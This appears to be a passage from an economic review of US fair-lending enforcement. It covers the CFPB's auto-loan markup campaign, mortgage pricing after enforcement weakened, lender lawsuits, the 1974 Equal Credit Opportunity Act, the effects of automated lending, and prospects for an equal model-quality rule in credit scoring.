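Car lenders don't record race, but mortgage lenders have to report it under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Butler and colleagues took a 1% sample of US credit files and matched people's mortgages to the HMDA records by location, size and year. This gave them the recorded race of about 79,000 people a year, so they didn't have to guess it from surnames. They compared interest rates by race on 25,697 car loans, adjusting for credit score, income, loan size and many other factors.

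| Gap between minority and comparable white borrowers | 2011–2013 | 2014–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra interest on car loans | 0.84 points | 0.35 points |
| Shortfall in approval rate | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |

The interest rate gap fell by 58%. Butler and colleagues estimate that the average gap of 70 basis points costs $410 per loan in present value, so a fall of 49 basis points would save about $290.

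The timing and location of the fall in the gap suggest that enforcement caused it. The gap showed no clear trend before 2013, then dropped sharply between 2013 and 2014. Nearly all of the drop came in counties where non-bank lenders, such as car makers' finance companies, made the most loans. The CFPB had singled out these lenders, which work through dealers. A gradual decline in prejudice would be unlikely to appear in one year and mainly in those counties.

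Lenders didn't respond by refusing more minority applicants. The approval gap shrank slightly, though the change was too small to distinguish from chance. If lenders had needed the extra interest to cover risk, some loans to minority borrowers would have become unprofitable without it, and lenders would have stopped making them.

Everyone in the study's sample had a mortgage, so it leaves out renters, who include many of the borrowers with the weakest credit. The estimated fall in the gap across the whole market, 49 basis points, is also surprisingly large, given that regulators alleged markup gaps of 20 to 29 basis points at Ally. Other lenders may have had wider gaps and closed them for fear of enforcement, or something besides enforcement may have contributed. The sample included fewer than 5,000 car loans to minority borrowers, so the true fall could also be smaller than the estimate.

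Dealers could have recovered the lost interest by charging more for the car, which Butler and colleagues couldn't observe. Adding about $270 to the price would make up for 49 basis points of interest on a five-year, $20,000 loan. Melzer and Schroeder (2015), in *Loan Contracting in the Presence of Usury Limits*, found a similar response to legal caps on interest rates. When the caps were low enough to bind, dealers financed their customers' purchases themselves and raised the price of the car, and monthly payments stayed about the same.

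A cap on dealers' markups may work differently from a cap on the whole interest rate, because it still lets the lender charge for risk. Grunewald, Lanning and colleagues (2023), in *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation*, used administrative data on car loans to estimate a model of the market. They predict that banning discretionary markups would lower average transaction prices. This prediction doesn't show what dealers did after 2013, but it suggests that they would not recover everything they lost from a ban.

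### When enforcement eased

The data in the car loan study end in 2017, before President Trump signed the resolution cancelling the CFPB's car-lending guidance on 21 May 2018. Scott Pett, writing for Rice University's business school, where two of the study's authors work, leaves open whether the progress lasted.

Lenders appear to have relaxed their limits on dealer markups. In 2018, Hoffman reported in *Lingering CFPB Consent Order Restricts 3 Lenders to Lower Dealer Markups* that the industry was returning to its usual cap of 200 to 250 basis points. Fifth Third, Toyota and Honda still had to keep to 125 under their settlements, the last of which ran until 2020. A higher cap gives dealers more room to charge some customers extra, but it doesn't show that they charged minority customers more. Oversight continued in New York, where the state's financial regulator issued its own guidance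 on car lending in August 2018, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles.

Ballew and Pears (2023), in *Banks' Commitment to Social Responsibility in Lending*, compared mortgage prices before and after the change of president in 2017, when fair-lending enforcement fell. Justice Department settlements over fair lending averaged $556 million per presidential term under Barack Obama and fell to $4.7 million under Donald Trump. After the change, mortgage spreads (the difference between a loan's rate and a benchmark rate) rose for Black and Hispanic borrowers and for people in poorer areas, relative to other borrowers. Approval rates didn't change, so banks seem to have kept lending to the same groups at higher prices.

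The increase was concentrated in banks with more than $10 billion in assets, which the CFPB supervises. Banks that federal agencies had fined earlier raised their spreads the most, even though they had promised permanent changes when they settled. Ballew and Pears found no link between the increase and banks' ratings on environmental and social matters.

HMDA records are weaker evidence than the matched credit files, because the public version contains no credit scores. Butler and colleagues found that leaving out credit history at least doubled the apparent effect of race on car loan rates. A before-and-after comparison removes this error if it is constant, but not if the groups' relative creditworthiness changes. Ballew and Pears report no such change overall. Until 2018, lenders had to report spreads only on higher-priced mortgages. The requirement then widened to most loans, so the mix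 of loans in the data could shift for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Weaker enforcement explains the larger increase at previously fined banks better than the reporting change does, because the reporting change also affected their rivals.

### Lawsuits and orders against mortgage lenders

Settlements with individual lenders offer another test because they happened at different times and places. Maury, Suher and Zhang (2026), in *Enforcing Fair Lending*, collected every fair lending legal action from 1991 to 2023, including suits by cities and private class actions. They used HMDA applications to compare each sued lender with its local competitors.

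Before the suits, these lenders refused Black applicants about 3 percentage points more often than their competitors did. Afterwards, their refusal rate for Black applicants fell by nearly 4 points, which closed about a third of the gap in refusal rates between their Black and white applicants. The change lasted at least four years. Other lenders in the same metropolitan area, which had not been sued, also lowered their refusal rate for Black applicants by about 1 point. This suggests that the suits deterred other lenders, and it means the main comparison slightly understates the suits' effect, because the competitors were changing too.

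A bank can lower its refusal rate without making more loans if it discourages weaker applicants from applying. The share of Black applicants who got a loan also rose, but discouraging weaker applicants would raise that share too. Maury and colleagues offer what they call circumstantial evidence that the extra loans went to creditworthy people. Regulators also tend to sue the banks whose figures look worst, and unusually bad figures often improve without any intervention.

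Settlements over redlining, the practice of avoiding minority neighbourhoods, often require lenders to spend money there. RISMedia, a property news site, describes settlements totalling $122 million, most of it for loan subsidies to more than 7,000 borrowers. That works out at roughly $9,000 to $17,000 each. The recipients clearly gained, but these figures don't show how many would have got a mortgage elsewhere, or whether the banks kept lending in those areas once the money ran out.

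Better management may help minority borrowers even when nobody has accused the bank of discrimination. Supervisors issue enforcement orders mostly over other problems, such as weak risk controls. An, Bushman and colleagues (2022) found in *Social Externalities of Bank Enforcement Actions* that banks increased mortgage lending to minorities, relative to white borrowers, after such orders ended. The increase was larger when the order had required better lending policies and tighter internal control of lending decisions.

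The researchers measured how much these banks lent to each group but not how accurately they predicted repayment. The banks may have learned to assess applicants better, which would make this the enforcement study closest to the question of model quality. But James Vickery (2021), an economist at the Philadelphia Fed who discussed the study at a conference, pointed out that the evidence also fits banks trying to please their regulators. The effect was stronger at banks with poor ratings for serving their communities, which had the most to gain from pleasing regulators.

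Publishing data puts milder pressure on lenders. HMDA has required them to disclose their mortgage lending since 1975, but the studies reviewed here use the disclosures as data and don't test whether disclosure changed lending. Ballew and Pears describe two studies of a related policy, the CFPB's publication of consumer complaints. Banks with more complaints received fewer mortgage applications, and some changed their lending, particularly where other enforcement reinforced the publicity.

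### Working wives and the 1974 act

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act had larger effects than any of these later campaigns because it ended an open and very common practice. Until the 1970s, mortgage lenders often counted only half of a wife's income, or none of it. Some asked for a doctor's letter confirming that a couple would have no more children. Suppose a husband earned $10,000, his wife earned $6,000, and a lender allowed mortgage payments of up to 25% of income. The couple would qualify for payments of $4,000 a year if the lender counted all of her pay, but only $3,250 if it counted half.

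Bartscher (2020), in *It Takes Two to Borrow*, used a survey that has followed the same American families since 1968. She compared couples in which the wife had worked before the reform with couples in which she had not. Home ownership rose by 6.5 percentage points more in the first group, and the share with a mortgage rose by 8 points more. She estimates that the new laws enabled 1.4 million couples to move into their own homes.

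Many states passed their own laws before the federal act took effect in October 1975. Because other things changed for working wives in the 1970s, Bartscher also compared couples with working wives in states that already had a law with similar couples in states that didn't yet. Home ownership rose by about 5 percentage points more in the states with a law, close to the national estimate, and the two groups of states had shown no difference beforehand. The survey lacked mortgage data for 1973 to 1975, so she couldn't make the same comparison for borrowing.

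Lenders don't appear to have made up for the change by charging more. Couples with and without a working wife paid very similar mortgage rates before and after the act. Some critics at the time expected lenders to pass on the costs of legal advice, training and new forms to all borrowers, and comparing the two kinds of couple would not detect such an increase.

The evidence for other groups is weaker. Single people borrowed more after the act, but single men's borrowing rose about as much as single women's, so the ban on sex discrimination probably wasn't the cause. Bartscher cites Helen Ladd's 1982 study of mortgage applications in California and New York, which concluded that the act had helped women more than racial minorities. Ladd had no data from before the act, so she couldn't measure the change directly. Some differences between men and women also remain. *Gender Differences in Credit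 Card Limits* (Blascak and Tranfaglia, 2025) found that among people who had applied for a mortgage alone, men's total card limits were about $1,300 higher than women's, mainly because of a large gap among people with the highest limits.

The ban on discounting wives' pay probably also improved lenders' judgment. Studies at the time suggested that women were no worse credit risks than men, and Bartscher's data suggest that wives worked slightly more, not less, after buying a home. The law made lenders consider useful information they had been discarding. An equal-quality rule for modern credit models would be harder to meet, because lenders could start counting wives' salaries immediately, but people with thin files have little loan history to count.

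### Could automation explain the change?

Lenders automated more of their decisions during the same decades, which may account for some of the improvement researchers credit to enforcement. Automation could narrow gaps by removing the discretion of loan officers and dealers.

Butler and colleagues studied people who applied for both a car loan and a credit card in the same year. Card companies, which automate most decisions, extended as much new credit to minority applicants as to comparable white applicants. Car lenders approved minority applicants less often, and the gap was three times as large in states where people more often searched Google for racial slurs. Among subprime borrowers, minorities were 2.3 percentage points less likely than comparable white borrowers to default on a car loan, which suggests that lenders had held them to a stricter standard. Coots and colleagues found the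 opposite on the automated platform they studied, where loans to Black borrowers earned less than other loans.

But automation is a poor explanation for the sudden fall in the car loan gap after 2013. Dealers kept setting markups in person. For automation to have caused the fall, computers would have had to take over that job within one year, mainly in the counties that the CFPB's campaign affected most.

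Robert Bartlett and his co-authors tested whether online lenders treat mortgage borrowers more equally. *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook chapter, summarises their results. After adjusting for risk, minority borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more on mortgages to buy a home (about $200 in the first year on a $250,000 mortgage) and 3.6 more on refinancing. According to the chapter, the price gap was 40% smaller at financial technology lenders than at lenders who meet customers face to face, and financial technology lenders had almost no gap in approvals.

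The 40% figure dates from a 2019 working paper, and the version published in 2022 is less favourable to automation. In that version, online lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders' on mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee, and smaller only on loans that the Federal Housing Administration insures. Lenders can use an algorithm to remove a loan officer's prejudice and still charge more to people who are less likely to shop around. Part of the remaining gap could come from borrowers choosing a higher rate in return for lower upfront fees, though Maury and colleagues cite research that still found discrimination after allowing for this.

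For small businesses, the main evidence comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's emergency loans during the pandemic. Sabrina Howell and her co-authors (2024) found that Black-owned firms got these loans mostly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. This is good evidence that automation can remove bias from handling applications. The findings don't cover predictions of repayment, which lenders didn't need to make because the government bore the credit risk.

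Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo studied recent mortgage approvals using confidential HMDA data, which include credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems. Risk factors such as scores and debts explained all but 1 to 2 percentage points of the racial gap in refusals, and the researchers think differences they couldn't observe explain at least some of that remainder. Their findings are compatible with Maury and colleagues' larger figures, which cover a much longer period and come from the minority of lenders that were sued.

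However, a gap in approval rates that credit scores explain can still be unfair to some applicants. If a creditworthy Black applicant's score is too low, a study that adjusts for scores will count the refusal as justified. Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would close nearly half of the approval gap between minority and other mortgage applicants. Replacing loan officers with a model can therefore end one kind of discrimination without fixing unequal model quality.

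### Has anyone tested an equal-quality rule?

No lender in the United States or the European Union has yet had to follow a rule requiring equal model quality, so nobody appears to have measured how such a rule affects borrowers. Even the CFPB's letter to Upstart only required the company to measure its accuracy by group.

Studies of rules on approvals and prices show that lenders respond to what regulators check. The CFPB's campaign on car loans targeted interest rates, and rates changed while approvals barely did. Mortgage prices rose for minority borrowers when the threat of enforcement weakened, but approvals did not change. Lenders would probably also respond to a rule about error rates if examiners measured those rates and the threat of penalties lasted.

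Complying with a rule on equal model quality is much less certain to be as cheap or harmless as capping dealers' markups on car loans. A dealer adds the markup after the lender has priced the risk, so the lender can cap it without learning anything new about the borrower. Better predictions for people with thin credit files cost money, which gives lenders a stronger reason to avoid these applicants. The fact that car loan approvals did not fall after 2013 is therefore only weak evidence that they would hold up under such a rule.

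Approval figures also can't show whether a lender's predictions improved. Suppose a bank treats 1,000 Black applicants as the lender in the earlier example treated group B. A settlement then leads it to refuse 40 fewer of them (4 percentage points). If it chooses those 40 at random from the applicants it would have refused, about 27 will repay and 13 will default. The true positive rate rises by about 3 points, but the false positive rate rises by nearly 7. If the bank uses better data to choose them, all 40 might repay. Maury and colleagues' main measure would show the same improvement in both cases.

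To test an equal-quality rule, researchers would need repayment records, reliable data on race or sex, and lenders that came under the rule at different times. Credit files matched to HMDA records provide the first two for people with mortgages. Economists could use these data to compare a score's AUC by race before and after a rule, but they would miss many people who have never had a mortgage, who are the most likely to have thin files. The EU's requirement to report accuracy by group, due to take effect in December 2027, could allow a first test of whether measurement alone changes anything, if researchers can obtain comparable figures from before that date.
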